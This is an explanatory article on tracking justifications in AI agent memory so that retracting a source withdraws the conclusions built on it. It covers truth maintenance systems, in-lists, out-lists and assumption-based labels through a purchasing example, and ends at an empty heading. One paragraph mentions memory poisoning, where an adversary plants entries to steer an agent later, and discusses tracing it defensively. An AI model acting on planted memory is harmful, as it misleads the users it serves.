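# Justification tracking in agent memory: how retracting a source can withdraw the conclusions built on it

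## What goes wrong when an agent keeps conclusions without their reasons?

Justification tracking means storing each conclusion in an AI agent's memory with a record of what it is based on. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, sometimes for weeks, using tools such as web search or email. It might read an article and save a conclusion drawn from it. If the publisher later retracts the article, the conclusion stays in memory, along with anything the agent has since built on it. If the agent has also saved its reasons, a program can use them to trace which conclusions depended on the article and find those that have lost their support.

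In the late 1970s, AI researchers began building truth maintenance systems, program components that record justifications and work out which beliefs currently have support. A *belief* here is a stored record that the agent treats as true when it reasons or acts. The term doesn't imply inner experience. A *justification* records that the agent holds one belief because it holds certain others, and sometimes because it does not hold certain others.

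### What agent memory consists of

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it sees text from an earlier conversation only if a program puts that text back in. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a very simple way to do this. Claude keeps a directory of text files, which it checks before starting a task, adds to as it learns, and reads again in later conversations. It can view, create, edit, rename and delete files, one file or directory at a time. No command records that one file was based on another.

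Larger memories hold thousands of short records, too many to read before each task, so the agent fetches a handful per request, usually by similarity search. A program converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together, and returns the records nearest to the request. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls the whole process a write-manage-read loop. At step *t*, the agent reads what seems relevant to the current input from its memory *M<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action. An update function then uses the input, the action and the result to turn *M<sub>t</sub>* into *M<sub>t+1</sub>*. What the agent stores affects what it does, which affects what it stores next, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

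Most new conclusions come from the "manage" part of the loop. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date's format on three separate days, and the agent condenses these episodes into the general fact that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The agent draws on such facts to form rules, on rules to form stored procedures (usually called skills), and on all three to make plans. A *dependant* of a record is any belief, summary, skill or plan that the agent derived from it, directly or through several steps.

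Condensing also loses information. Du describes "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rare details, so that an instruction never to touch the production database might vanish by the third round. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines repeated compression in simulated households, online shopping and everyday apps. Agents that kept compressing their experience into written lessons improved briefly or held steady, then got worse, sometimes performing below the same agents with no memory. This happened even though the agents had already solved the problems or been given correct solutions. A lesson can therefore become faulty even when its sources are sound, and the fault is hard to detect if the lesson is no longer linked to the episodes that produced it.

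### A supplier, three sources and a plan

A *source* is the page, tool result, person, sensor or other agent that a record in memory came from. Suppose an agent that handles purchasing for a manufacturer has the following in memory.

| Record | Content | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | The supplier is certified | Source A, a trade article |
| b2 | It delivers in ten days | Source B, an email |
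| b3 | It can fill the March order | b1 and b2 together; separately, source C, a site audit |
| Plan | Cancel the backup supplier | b3 |

The important entry is b3, because it has two justifications. The first depends on both the article and the email, while the second comes from the audit and is independent of them.

If the magazine retracts its article, the agent should stop relying on b1, which had no other support. It should keep b3, because the audit still supports it, and it can keep the plan. If the auditors later retract their audit as well, b3 no longer has enough support, because the email alone does not establish that the supplier can fill the order. The agent should then stop using b3 and the plan that depends on it, preferably before anyone cancels the backup supplier.

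### Four events that look alike

"That article turned out to be no good" could describe at least four different events, and they call for different responses.

A *retraction* takes a source or premise out of use without asserting that what it said is false. The supplier may well be certified, but the agent no longer has a reason to think so. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) defines the right answer after a retraction as whatever follows from E₁ = E₀ \ R, where E₀ is the original evidence and R is the retracted part. Nothing is added to the evidence, not even the negation of R. In the paper's example, a rule selects the candidate who has priority, or otherwise the one with the highest score. A candidate who loses priority should still win if they also have the highest score. After a retraction, the agent must therefore check what else supports each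 conclusion that depended on the retracted item, but it may not need to change any of them.

A *correction* replaces a record with a different value. Suppose the supplier writes again to say that delivery takes twenty days. The agent has to re-evaluate b3 using the new figure, and the result may count against b3, which a retraction never does. If twenty days is too long for March, the agent has to resolve the conflict between the new figure and the audit.

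Academic publishing distinguishes these two events differently. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*, a journal should issue a correction for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact, and a retraction when the findings are unreliable. The criteria also allow retraction of a systematic review whose conclusions rely on corrected or retracted content, so the duty to reconsider extends to work that depends on the changed source. But a journal's editor has already judged whether the conclusions still hold. An agent that receives a new delivery time has no such judgement to rely on, and even a small change can rule out the March order.

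The old value also has to be taken out of current use, because adding a correction next to the old record is a poor way to correct it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, four numbered statements and told it that later ones replace earlier ones. It answered all 74 questions correctly when it saw the newest fact and three unrelated statements, but only 33 when the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. The larger Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell only to 87.8%. The outdated values often matched common knowledge while the "new" ones were invented, so the models' training probably accounted for some of the errors.

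A true record can also *go out of date*. The supplier held its certificate when the article appeared, but the certificate expired in February. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that updating a knowledge base when the world changes needs different rules from adding new information about a world that has stayed the same. An agent that treats the expiry as an error will wrongly conclude that the company bought from an uncertified supplier in January. It should reconsider whatever depends on the supplier being certified *now* and keep the old record for questions about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, build a memory system around this requirement, marking superseded records rather than deleting them.

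Often no one tells the agent that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they broke a leg playing basketball. The later remark doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's answer when the user next asks for help planning their commute. A search for memories about commuting will still return the one about cycling. *STALE* calls this an implicit conflict, and the best model tested handled such cases correctly 55.2% of the time. Here too the old record was true, and it may apply again once the leg heals.

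Finally, an entry may be *poisoned*, meaning that an adversary planted or altered it to steer the agent's later behaviour. The agent must withdraw what depends on the entry, as after a retraction, but it must also suspect everything else that came in by the same route, including records that do not depend on the entry. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, so a developer could find everything from the suspect session. That search would miss a plan that another agent wrote a month later based on the poisoned entry, because the plan would be labelled with a different session.

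### Withdrawing too little and withdrawing too much

*Withdrawal* means taking a dependant out of use because its support has failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues call it under-invalidation when an agent keeps using a record it should have withdrawn, and over-invalidation when it withdraws a record it should have kept in use.

If the agent responds to the retraction by deleting only the article's record, b1 stays in memory, because it is a separate record in the agent's own words. The next time a customer asks whether the supplier is certified, the agent will find b1 and say yes. If the agent deletes b1 as well, b3 remains. That is the right result while the audit stands, but the agent has reached it by luck, because the text of b3 is the same whether the audit supports it or nothing does. When the auditors retract too, deleting the audit's record changes nothing in b3 or the plan, and the cancellation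 goes ahead.

Real systems can keep conclusions after their sources have been corrected or deleted. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, list typical cases in which a deleted preference survives in a summary, a corrected tool result in a cached output, and details of an obsolete interface in a stored procedure. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers mostly treat an update as a local edit, which changes the record but rarely prompts a review of the summaries, skills or commitments derived from the old value. Deletion has the same weakness, since a summary written beforehand can still contain the deleted fact. Only 27 of the 435 works offered any form of rollback.

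The opposite response is to delete everything that mentions the main supplier. That removes the email and the audit, which nobody has questioned, along with b2 and b3. The company then has to repeat a site visit to learn what it already knew. The deletion may also miss the one record that could do real harm, the plan to "cancel the backup supplier", because it might not mention the main supplier.

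An agent could distrust every stored conclusion whenever any source fails. This would stop it from relying on unsupported conclusions, but sources keep failing over a long deployment, so the agent would end up rechecking everything as if it had no memory.

Medical reviews that relied on later-retracted trials show the risks of either discarding or keeping every conclusion built on a retracted source. According to *Beyond retractions*, a commentary from the BMJ Group, removing the retracted trials changed the statistical significance of 16% of the meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) and reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%. At least three in four therefore kept both their direction and their significance, so discarding every analysis that included a retracted trial would have wasted a lot of sound work. Keeping them all was no better, because evidence from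 the distorted reviews was used in 157 clinical guidelines.

Withdrawing a conclusion needlessly usually means the agent has to repeat a check, while failing to withdraw a bad one can spoil whatever the agent does next. It therefore makes sense to accept some needless withdrawals for a plan that is hard to reverse, such as ending a contract with a backup supplier, but not for a note about date formats.

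### Why similarity search does not find the dependants

When a source is retracted, an agent needs to review the conclusions derived from it. Even a good similarity search can't identify them, because it measures how alike two entries are, not whether one was derived from the other. Du writes that a store of embeddings can answer "what's most similar?" but not "what caused what?"

A search on the text of the notice will probably return the article's record and b1, since both concern the supplier's certification. It is much less likely to return b3, which concerns an order in March, and even less likely to return the plan. It may well return a record that a different supplier holds the same certificate, even though that record came from a government register and is unrelated to the article. Wang, Liu and colleagues include this kind of record in their test cases, one that resembles the failed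 record but does not depend on it. A system that withdraws records by resemblance would wrongly remove it.

Zhao and colleagues separate the two relations by storing two kinds of link between records. An influence link from *u* to *v* means that the agent used *u* to produce *v*, while a semantic link only helps with retrieval. The *cascade* is the set of records that a retraction or correction may affect. It consists of the failed records and everything reachable from them along influence links. In the supplier example, the cascade from the article contains b1, b3 and the plan, but not b2 or the other supplier's certificate. Every record in the cascade needs review, and b3 can pass because the audit supports it.

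The search gets even harder as time passes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that publishes software. In its first session, the assistant learns that a library uses a model signed with a particular cryptographic key. It checks the library, the model and the key, and all three pass. In session 23, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked, but doesn't mention the library. When the user asks the assistant to publish the library in session 29, the key doesn't come up. The assistant finds its note that the library passed, which was accurate when written, and publishes the library.

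The researchers argue that a more intelligent reader cannot fix this, and their argument also applies to the supplier example. Suppose two memories are identical except that one also records the retraction of the article and the audit, and a manager asks the agent to go ahead with the plan. In both cases the search returns the plan and b3, and nothing about the article or the audit. The model receives the same text each time, so it must respond the same way (or with the same odds, if its output is partly random), even though going ahead is right in one case and refusing is right in the other. The agent can be right in both cases only by investigating the supplier again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save. In the researchers' tests, an agent with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the items whose support had failed somewhere upstream.

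A larger context window helps only until the chain gets longer or the store gets fuller. The connection was much easier to see when the agent first concluded that the supplier could fill the March order, because b1 and b2 were both in its context window. The agent could then have stored their link to b3 in a single line.

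## How does a system that records justifications withdraw a belief?

A justification-based truth maintenance system (TMS) works alongside a separate program, the reasoner. The reasoner draws conclusions, and the TMS tracks which ones still have support. When a source is retracted, the TMS follows the recorded justifications forward from it, withdraws the conclusions that have lost their support, and restores any that another justification still supports.

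The idea of recording justifications grew out of circuit analysis. Stallman and Sussman (1976), in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, built a program that recorded the rule and earlier facts behind each fact it deduced about a circuit. Users could read these justifications to follow the analysis, and the program used them to narrow its search when an analysis failed. Doyle (1977), working in the same MIT laboratory, moved the record-keeping into a separate component in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*. When a new justification changes a belief, this component re-evaluates the status of every belief that depends on it. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, surveyed the research that followed and judged the independent component to be the seminal idea, rather than any particular mechanism inside it.

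### The reasoner and the TMS

The reasoner in these early systems was a program that applied rules. In an agent today, it would mostly be the language model. The reasoner creates a *node* in the TMS for each record that matters. Each time it derives something, it sends the TMS a justification listing the nodes it used and the node it concluded.

*Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993), a textbook with working code, illustrates the split between the reasoner and the TMS with a graduate student named Robbie. One node stands for the rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and another for the fact that Robbie is a graduate student. The reasoner can conclude that Robbie is underpaid and overworked, but the TMS can't, because it doesn't read the text attached to a node. Once it has the justification, it can determine that the conclusion loses this support if either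 the rule or the fact is retracted.

The TMS works the same way whatever text its records contain, so the records can be English sentences. Wang and colleagues describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system over natural-language memory, in which a language model has to infer how new evidence bears on older records.

### In-lists and out-lists

Doyle described the full system in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). Its main type of justification is the support list, which Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes as a triple (*I*, *O*, *c*), where *I* is the in-list, *O* is the out-list and *c* is the consequent, the node that the justification supports. The justification is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. A node is in when it has at least one valid justification and out otherwise, subject to a condition on circular support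 described below.

A justification with two empty lists is always valid, so it makes its consequent a *premise*. One with nodes only in its in-list records an ordinary step of reasoning. One with nodes in its out-list lets the reasoner make an *assumption*, a belief held for lack of evidence against it.

Suppose a program assumes a meeting is on Wednesday. The justification for "the meeting is on Wednesday" has an empty in-list, and its out-list contains "the meeting is not on Wednesday". Nothing supports "not on Wednesday", so that node is out and the assumption is in. If the program then learns that the chair is away on Wednesdays, it adds a justification for "not on Wednesday", which comes in. The assumption's only justification is now invalid, so the assumption goes out, along with anything that rested on it alone, such as a room booking. If the chair's trip is cancelled, "not on Wednesday"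 loses its support and goes out, and the assumption comes back in without the program ever having edited it.

Being out is different from being false. A TMS of this kind has no built-in notion of negation, so a reasoner that needs one creates separate nodes for a statement and its opposite. Forbus and de Kleer set out the four combinations, which for the supplier's certificate look like this:

| | "Certified" is in | "Certified" is out |
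|---|---|---|
| **"Not certified" is in** | The records conflict | The agent takes the supplier to be uncertified |
| **"Not certified" is out** | The agent takes the supplier to be certified | The agent has no view |

Retracting the trade article moves the agent from the bottom left of this table to the bottom right. It would reach the top right only if another source gave it a reason to think the supplier had no certificate.

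### Losing the article, then the audit

In this notation, the purchasing agent's memory contains three premises: A (the trade article), B (the email) and C (the site audit). The other records have the following justifications, all with empty out-lists.

| Node | Content | In-list of each justification |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | The supplier is certified | {A} |
| b2 | It delivers in ten days | {B} |
| b3 | It can fill the March order | {b1, b2}, and separately {C} |
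| Plan | Cancel the backup supplier | {b3} |

When the magazine retracts its article, the agent removes the justification that made A a premise. A goes out, and so does b1, because its only justification needs A. b3's justification from b1 and b2 is then invalid, but its justification from C is still valid, so b3 and the plan stay in.

If the auditors then retract their report, C goes out. That leaves b3 without a valid justification, so b3 goes out, and so does the plan that depends on it.

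| After this event | A | B | C | b1 | b2 | b3 | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in | in | in | in | in | in | in |
| Article retracted | out | in | in | out | in | in | in |
| Audit retracted too | out | in | out | out | in | out | out |

The TMS keeps the justifications that have become invalid, so the agent doesn't have to repeat any of the reasoning if the magazine reinstates its article. A becomes a premise again, b1 comes back in, and b1 and b2 together bring back b3 and the plan.

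### Beliefs that support each other

Suppose the March order calls for certified parts. The agent reasons that any supplier able to fill it must be certified, so it adds a justification for b1 with b3 in its in-list. Because b1 already helps to support b3, the two beliefs now form a loop. Each step is reasonable on its own. An agent could easily create such a loop, for example by writing a summary from its notes and later restoring a lost note from the summary.

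The loop does no harm while the audit stands. After the article's retraction, b1 should stay in, because the audit supports b3 and b3 supports b1. The trouble starts when the auditors retract the audit too. A program that only counts valid justifications finds that b3 still has one, from b1 and b2, which are both in, and that b1 still has one, from b3. It therefore leaves both beliefs and the plan in place, although the only source left is an email about delivery times.

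Forbus and de Kleer warn of a "strong temptation" to write a retraction procedure that looks for another justification as soon as one fails and keeps the node if it finds one. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes deletion this way, with the program going forward from the deleted record and stopping at any node that has another justification. He then notes that chains of justifications may contain cycles, one of the problems that led researchers to develop systems that record assumptions directly.

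The remedy is to require *well-founded support*. A node has it when the TMS can arrange justifications in a sequence that starts from premises or assumptions and ends at the node, with each step using only nodes established earlier. At the start, one such sequence for b3 runs from A to b1, from B to b2, and then from b1 and b2 to b3. With the article and the audit gone, the only starting point is B, which leads only to b2, so neither b1 nor b3 has well-founded support.

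Searching for a complete sequence after every change would be slow. Instead, the TMS picks one valid justification for each node that is in and stores it as the node's *current support*. It picks these so that they never form a loop. For networks without out-lists, Forbus and de Kleer then retract a node in two phases:

1. Mark the node out. Mark out every node whose current support uses a node that has gone out, and carry on until there are no more. Do not look for other justifications yet.
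2. When that has finished, check each node that went out. If it has a justification whose in-list is now entirely in, mark the node in, make that justification its current support, and see whether it brings in any further nodes.

Suppose the article has already been retracted, so that b3 rests on the audit, and b1 and the plan both rest on b3. When the audit is retracted too, the first phase marks b3, b1 and the plan as out. In the second phase, b3 and b1 can't restore each other because both are out, and the plan depends on b3, so all three stay out. Waiting until the first phase ends before restoring any belief breaks the loop, because by then neither b1 nor b3 can count as evidence for the other.

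The same procedure gives the right answer when only the article is retracted, though it may mark some beliefs as out and then restore them. If b3's current support was the justification from b1 and b2, the first phase marks b1, b3 and the plan as out. The second phase then restores b3 from the audit, and the plan and b1 from b3. If b3's current support was the audit from the start, b3 never goes out. Which of these happens can depend on the order in which the justifications arrived, but the final labels are the same.

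However, an agent that read the plan's label halfway through the update would get the wrong answer. The textbook's code does not let another process use the network during an update, and an agent memory shared between sessions would need an equivalent lock.

### A set of reasons may have no acceptable state, or several

The two-phase procedure relies on the fact that, without out-lists, taking a node out can never bring another one in. Out-lists remove that guarantee, as the meeting example showed. A more general test of whether the labels are right is therefore needed, and Doyle supplied one in 1992. If *R* is the set of recorded reasons and *N* is the set of nodes that are in, then (*N*, *R*) is a *legal state* when two conditions hold:

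1. Every valid reason has its effect. If (*I*, *O*, *c*) is in *R*, all of *I* is in *N* and none of *O* is in *N*, then *c* is in *N*.
2. Every node in *N* has a non-circular argument. There is a finite sequence of steps leading to it in which each reason's in-list nodes appear earlier and none of its out-list nodes is in *N*.

These conditions guard against opposite errors in withdrawing beliefs. An agent that dropped b3 while the audit stood would break condition 1, because it would be ignoring a valid reason. An agent that lost both the article and the audit but kept b1 and b3 because they supported each other would satisfy condition 1 but break condition 2.

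When no reason has an out-list, there is always exactly one legal state. With out-lists, there may be none, one or several:

| Reasons | Legal states |
|---|---|
| ({}, {}, α) | One: α is in |
| ({}, {α}, β) and ({}, {β}, α) | Two: α is in and β is out, or the reverse |
| ({}, {α}, α) | None |

The pair of reasons with two legal states might represent an agent that plans to order from one supplier unless it is ordering from another, and vice versa. Either choice is acceptable, and the reasons don't favour one. Doyle wanted the TMS to choose the legal state closest to the current one, meaning that no other legal state could be reached by making only some of the same changes. Finding the closest state quickly is hard, so the 1979 program only approximated it. Two agents with identical reasons may therefore hold different beliefs because their histories differ.

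The reason with no legal state supports α only while α is out. If α is out, the reason is valid and α must come in, but then the reason becomes invalid and α loses its support. An agent is unlikely to record such a reason in one step, but it could do so in two. Suppose it trusts a magazine article unless it has grounds to think the magazine unreliable, and the article reports that the magazine invents its stories. Trusting the article gives the agent grounds to distrust it, and distrusting it removes those grounds, so no assignment of in and out satisfies both conditions.

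Out-lists cause trouble only when a loop of dependencies runs through them. Forbus and de Kleer found systems with out-lists "surprisingly hard to use" and left them out of their book's programs, and McAllester observed that most practical applications did without them. Ben-Eliyahu (1996), in *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, explains that legal states correspond exactly to the "stable models" studied in logic programming, as Charles Elkan had shown in 1990. A set of rules has exactly one stable model when no loop of dependencies runs through an out-list. An agent can check for such loops when it adds a justification, before any source fails.

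### Retracting a source for a reason

Out-lists are especially useful to an agent for recording why it withdrew a belief. In the supplier example, the agent retracted the article by removing the justification that made it a premise. This works, but it leaves no record of the reason. If the retraction notice turns out to concern a different article with a similar title, somebody has to remember that the agent acted on the notice and put the premise back.

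The agent could instead store each source as an assumption from the start. The article would have the justification ({}, {"A is discredited"}, A), which keeps A in until there is a reason to discredit it. When the notice arrives, the agent stores it as a new node and uses it to justify "A is discredited". "A is discredited" comes in and A goes out, with the same consequences for b1 as before. If the notice proves mistaken, the agent retracts it. "A is discredited" then loses its only support and goes out, so A and b1 come back in.

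The retraction is now itself a belief, with its own justification and dependants. If two independent notices discredit the article, withdrawing one leaves it discredited. Doyle points out that a system can extend this by letting reasons support or defeat other reasons, so that it makes every change of belief by adding a reason rather than deleting one.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

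An agent that receives a retraction notice knows which source failed. More often, an agent discovers only that its beliefs conflict and has to find out which one to give up. Shapiro describes the simplest method, chronological backtracking, with a database that received 100 assertions in order. Adding the 101st reveals a contradiction, so the program retracts the 100th, then the 99th, and so on until the contradiction disappears. If the third assertion is at fault, the program makes 98 retractions to find it, 97 of them unnecessary.

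*Dependency-directed backtracking* uses the justifications to go straight to the assumptions behind the conflict. Suppose the program that assumed a Wednesday meeting also assumes that it will be in the large room, unless it has a reason to use another one. It then reads in the building's diary that the large room is taken on Wednesdays. The program resolves the conflict as follows:

1. The reasoner creates a node, marks it as a contradiction, and gives it a justification from "Wednesday", "large room" and the diary entry. All three are in, so the contradiction comes in.
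2. The backtracker traces the contradiction's support to the assumptions underneath it. It finds Wednesday and the large room. The diary entry is a premise, so it is not a candidate.
3. It chooses one assumption to defeat, say Wednesday.
4. It finds a node in that assumption's out-list, "not on Wednesday", and gives it a new justification from "large room" and the diary entry.

The backtracker records that the meeting can't be on Wednesday because it is in the large room and that room is taken. "Not on Wednesday" then comes in, and "Wednesday" and the contradiction go out, but the backtracker deletes nothing. If the other booking is cancelled, the diary entry goes out, the new justification fails, and the meeting moves back to Wednesday. The same happens if the program switches to a smaller room. A program that had deleted "Wednesday" would have nothing to restore in either case.

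The justification also prevents the program from repeating its mistake. Whenever it considers the large room while the other booking stands, it immediately adopts the belief "not on Wednesday" without having to rediscover the conflict.

Step 3 is the weak point because the recorded justifications identify the suspects but give little help in choosing between them. Doyle's backtracker chose by how the assumptions depended on one another, but in this example neither depends on the other. According to Shapiro, SNeBR showed the user all the suspects and asked for a decision, while a later system let the user rank assertions by importance in advance. An agent that works unattended for weeks would need some ranking of this kind.

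It would also need to avoid treating too much as certain. Doyle's backtracker defeats assumptions and never removes premises, so a contradiction that rests entirely on premises stays in. Suppose the supplier now writes that delivery takes twenty days, which is too long for March, while the audit still supports b3. If the agent has stored both sources as premises, it can detect the conflict but cannot resolve it. If it has stored them as assumptions, each with an out-list entry that could discredit it, the backtracker can defeat one of them.

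### What the TMS leaves to the reasoner

The label "in" means only that the recorded reasons support a belief, not that the belief is true or even likely. If the trade article was wrong and nobody challenges it, b1 stays "in" indefinitely. The TMS also doesn't weigh sources, so a careless audit supports b3 as well as a careful one does.

A TMS also doesn't keep beliefs consistent, though Doyle complained that many descriptions of his system claimed it did. "The supplier is certified" and "the supplier has no certificate" can both be in for months, because the TMS treats them as just two nodes. The reasoner has to notice that they conflict and declare a contradiction. In an agent, the language model must have both records in its context window at some point, or some other process must look for conflicts.

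The quality of the result also depends on the justifications themselves, since the TMS cannot tell when one is missing or wrong. Small errors in recording can have large effects:

- If the agent stores b1 as a premise and forgets the link to the article, retracting the article leaves b1 in.
- If it forgets the link from the audit to b3, retracting the article takes out b3 and the plan, even though the audit still supports them.
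- If it records b1 and b2 as two separate justifications for b3, when b3 needs both of them, the email alone will keep b3 and the plan in after the article and the audit have gone.

The last of these errors is easy to overlook because all the right links are present. A store that only lists b3's "sources" as b1, b2 and C has the same defect. It contains enough information to find the cascade but not to decide which beliefs in it should be kept.

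The rule that a valid justification must have its effect can also be inconvenient. Forbus and de Kleer call it "a very rigid form of rationality". An agent that comes to doubt b3 can't drop it while it still believes the audit. It has to defeat the audit or, if the justification linking the audit to b3 has an out-list, add a reason against that step. This takes more work than deleting a line from a text file, but it forces the agent to record its objection.

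### What an update costs

Without out-lists, updating the labels takes little computation. Doyle puts the worst case at the cube of the number of beliefs that the reasons mention, and says that updates usually take much less. McAllester finds that a complete labelling takes time proportional to the total size of the recorded constraints. A memory of 10,000 records with three justifications each, and four nodes in each in-list, has 120,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can go through in well under a second. A typical retraction takes less time, because the TMS starts from the existing labels and visits only the nodes that the change might affect.

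With unrestricted out-lists, finding a legal state is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Ben-Eliyahu shows that if *k* different nodes appear in out-lists, there can be at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> legal states, or about a million for *k* = 20. But if no cycle passes through an out-list, there is only one legal state, and it can again be found in time proportional to the length of the rules. An agent that uses out-lists only to discredit sources stays within this fast case however many sources it has, as long as no source's contents affect, directly or through other records, whether the agent trusts that source. Two magazines that each describe the other as unreliable would break this condition.

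Storage grows steadily because the TMS keeps old justifications in case their support returns. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it would take to derive the conclusions again. Forbus and de Kleer advise against a TMS when the inference rules take little computation to run, because looking up a stored result then saves little. An agent's conclusions are seldom that easy to derive. Deriving b3 again would take at least another call to a language model, and possibly another site visit.

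When to update labels depends on how often the agent consults its beliefs compared with how often they change. Most systems update every affected label as soon as a source fails, so that later look-ups are immediate. The alternative is to work out a node's label only when the agent needs it, which takes less computation if retractions are frequent and look-ups are rare. An agent that reads its memory at every step and loses a source once a week should update its labels as soon as the source fails.

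These labels describe only one situation at a time. To find out whether the plan would still be justified without the audit, the agent has to retract the audit, update the network, read the plan's label, and restore everything. This is trivial for one source, but to find out which combinations of sources the plan could do without, the agent would have to repeat the process for every combination, and even 20 sources have more than a million.

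## What does it add to record every set of assumptions behind a belief?

An *assumption-based TMS*, or ATMS, stores with each belief the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. The agent can then check which beliefs would survive the loss of any group of sources, without having to retract those sources and relabel the network each time.

De Kleer developed the design in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) after writing programs that reason about electronic circuits. One program looked for faults by assuming that each component worked, predicting how the circuit should behave, and comparing the prediction with measurements. A mismatch meant that at least one assumption was wrong, and the program had to compare incompatible guesses about which. A justification-based TMS made this awkward because it works with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

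### Environments and labels

An *assumption* in an ATMS is a decision to rely on something. In the supplier example, let A be the decision to trust the trade article, B the decision to trust the email, and C the decision to trust the site audit. An *environment* is a set of assumptions, such as {A, B}. A belief holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions by the recorded justifications. De Kleer calls an inconsistent environment a *nogood*. Any set that contains a nogood is also a nogood.

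A belief's *label* is the list of its smallest consistent environments:

| Record | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | The supplier is certified | {A} |
| b2 | It delivers in ten days | {B} |
| b3 | It can fill the March order | {A, B} and {C} |
| Plan | Cancel the backup supplier | {A, B} and {C} |

The plan has the same label as b3 because b3 is its only support. The label leaves out the intermediate steps, but the ATMS also keeps the justifications because it needs them to work out labels and explain conclusions.

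After every update, the ATMS guarantees that each label has four properties:

- **Consistent:** no environment in the label is a nogood.
- **Sound:** the belief follows from every environment in the label. If b3's label included {B}, the agent would keep b3 on the strength of an email about delivery times.
- **Complete:** every consistent environment in which the belief holds contains at least one environment from the label. If {C} were missing from b3's label, the agent would drop b3 on losing the article, even though the audit still supports it.
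- **Minimal:** no environment in the label contains another. Adding {A, C} to b3's label would wrongly suggest that the audit needs the article's help.

Soundness prevents the agent from keeping conclusions that have lost their support, and completeness prevents it from withdrawing conclusions that still have support. Both are relative to the recorded justifications, so a missing one does as much harm here as in a justification-based TMS.

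### Working out a label

When the reasoner adds a justification, the ATMS updates the label of the belief that it supports:

1. Choose one environment from the label of each belief in the justification's in-list, and merge them into a single set. Do this for every possible choice.
2. Add the resulting sets to the belief's existing label.
3. Delete every environment that contains a nogood, and every environment that contains another one in the list.
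4. If the label has changed, repeat the process for each belief that has this one in a justification. If the node is a contradiction, record its environments as nogoods instead, and delete them and everything that contains them from all labels.

For b3, the justification from b1 and b2 produces {A, B}, and the justification from the audit adds {C}. Suppose the agent then finds the supplier in a fourth source, D, a government register of certificate holders. The label of b1 becomes {A} and {D}. Step 4 carries the change to b3, whose label becomes {A, B}, {B, D} and {C}, and then to the plan.

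Beliefs that support each other need no special treatment. Suppose again, this time without the register, that b3 also supports b1, because only a certified supplier could fill the order. The ATMS passes b3's environments to b1. It deletes {A, B}, which contains b1's existing {A}, but keeps {C}, so b1's label is now {A} and {C}. Combining b1 with b2 then gives b3 the sets {A, B} and {B, C}. The first is already in b3's label and the second contains {C}, so b3's label stays the same and the update stops. De Kleer points out that an environment passed around a loop always comes back containing one that was already there, so step 3 removes it. If the agent stops trusting both the article and the audit, neither b1 nor b3 has an environment made up only of trusted sources, and the loop can't keep them in use.

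### Retraction as a look-up

To retract the article, the agent removes A from the set of assumptions it currently trusts. The labels don't change. A belief has support if at least one environment in its label contains only trusted assumptions.

| The agent trusts | b1 | b2 | b3 and the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | supported | supported | supported |
| B and C | unsupported | supported | supported by {C} |
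| A and B | supported | supported | supported by {A, B} |
| B only | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Removing A from the trusted set can affect only beliefs with A in their labels. De Kleer's program finds those beliefs quickly because each environment has a list of the beliefs it supports. The test is also fast because the program stores an environment as a row of bits, one for each assumption. With up to 64 sources, a computer can compare two environments in a couple of instructions. If the magazine reinstates its article, the agent puts A back in the trusted set.

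Forbus and de Kleer base the choice between the two designs on when each does its computation. A justification-based TMS does it whenever the agent changes its assumptions, while an ATMS does it when justifications arrive. The justification-based TMS therefore needs less computation if the agent rarely changes its assumptions, and the ATMS needs less if the agent changes them often, for instance because it checks before each important step whether it would still go ahead without a particular source.

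Labels also show how few assumptions have to fail for the agent to lose a belief. Shapiro explains that to remove a derived belief from an ATMS's current context, the agent must give up at least one assumption from each of the belief's environments. For b3, that means C and either A or B, so it takes two failures to lose b3 but only one to lose b1. Counting environments can overstate this number, because a belief with the label {A, B} and {B, D} loses both environments if the agent stops trusting B. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent has to rank memories rather than just admit or reject them, so PACMI gives each record a graded validity. The number of failures a belief can withstand could be one input to such a ranking.

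The agent could also retract the article permanently by declaring {A} a nogood, which deletes every environment containing A. This shortens the labels but takes a lot of computation to undo, because taking back a nogood can affect every label in the network. If a source might be reinstated, it is better to leave the labels alone and change the trusted set.

Sometimes the agent doubts a step of reasoning rather than a source. De Kleer handles this by adding an extra assumption to the justification. Let J be the assumption that passing this audit shows that a supplier can fill a large order. The audit's environment in b3's label then becomes {C, J}, and the agent can give up J while still trusting the audit. But every extra assumption can make labels longer, and Forbus and de Kleer advise using as few as possible.

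### An audit copied from the article

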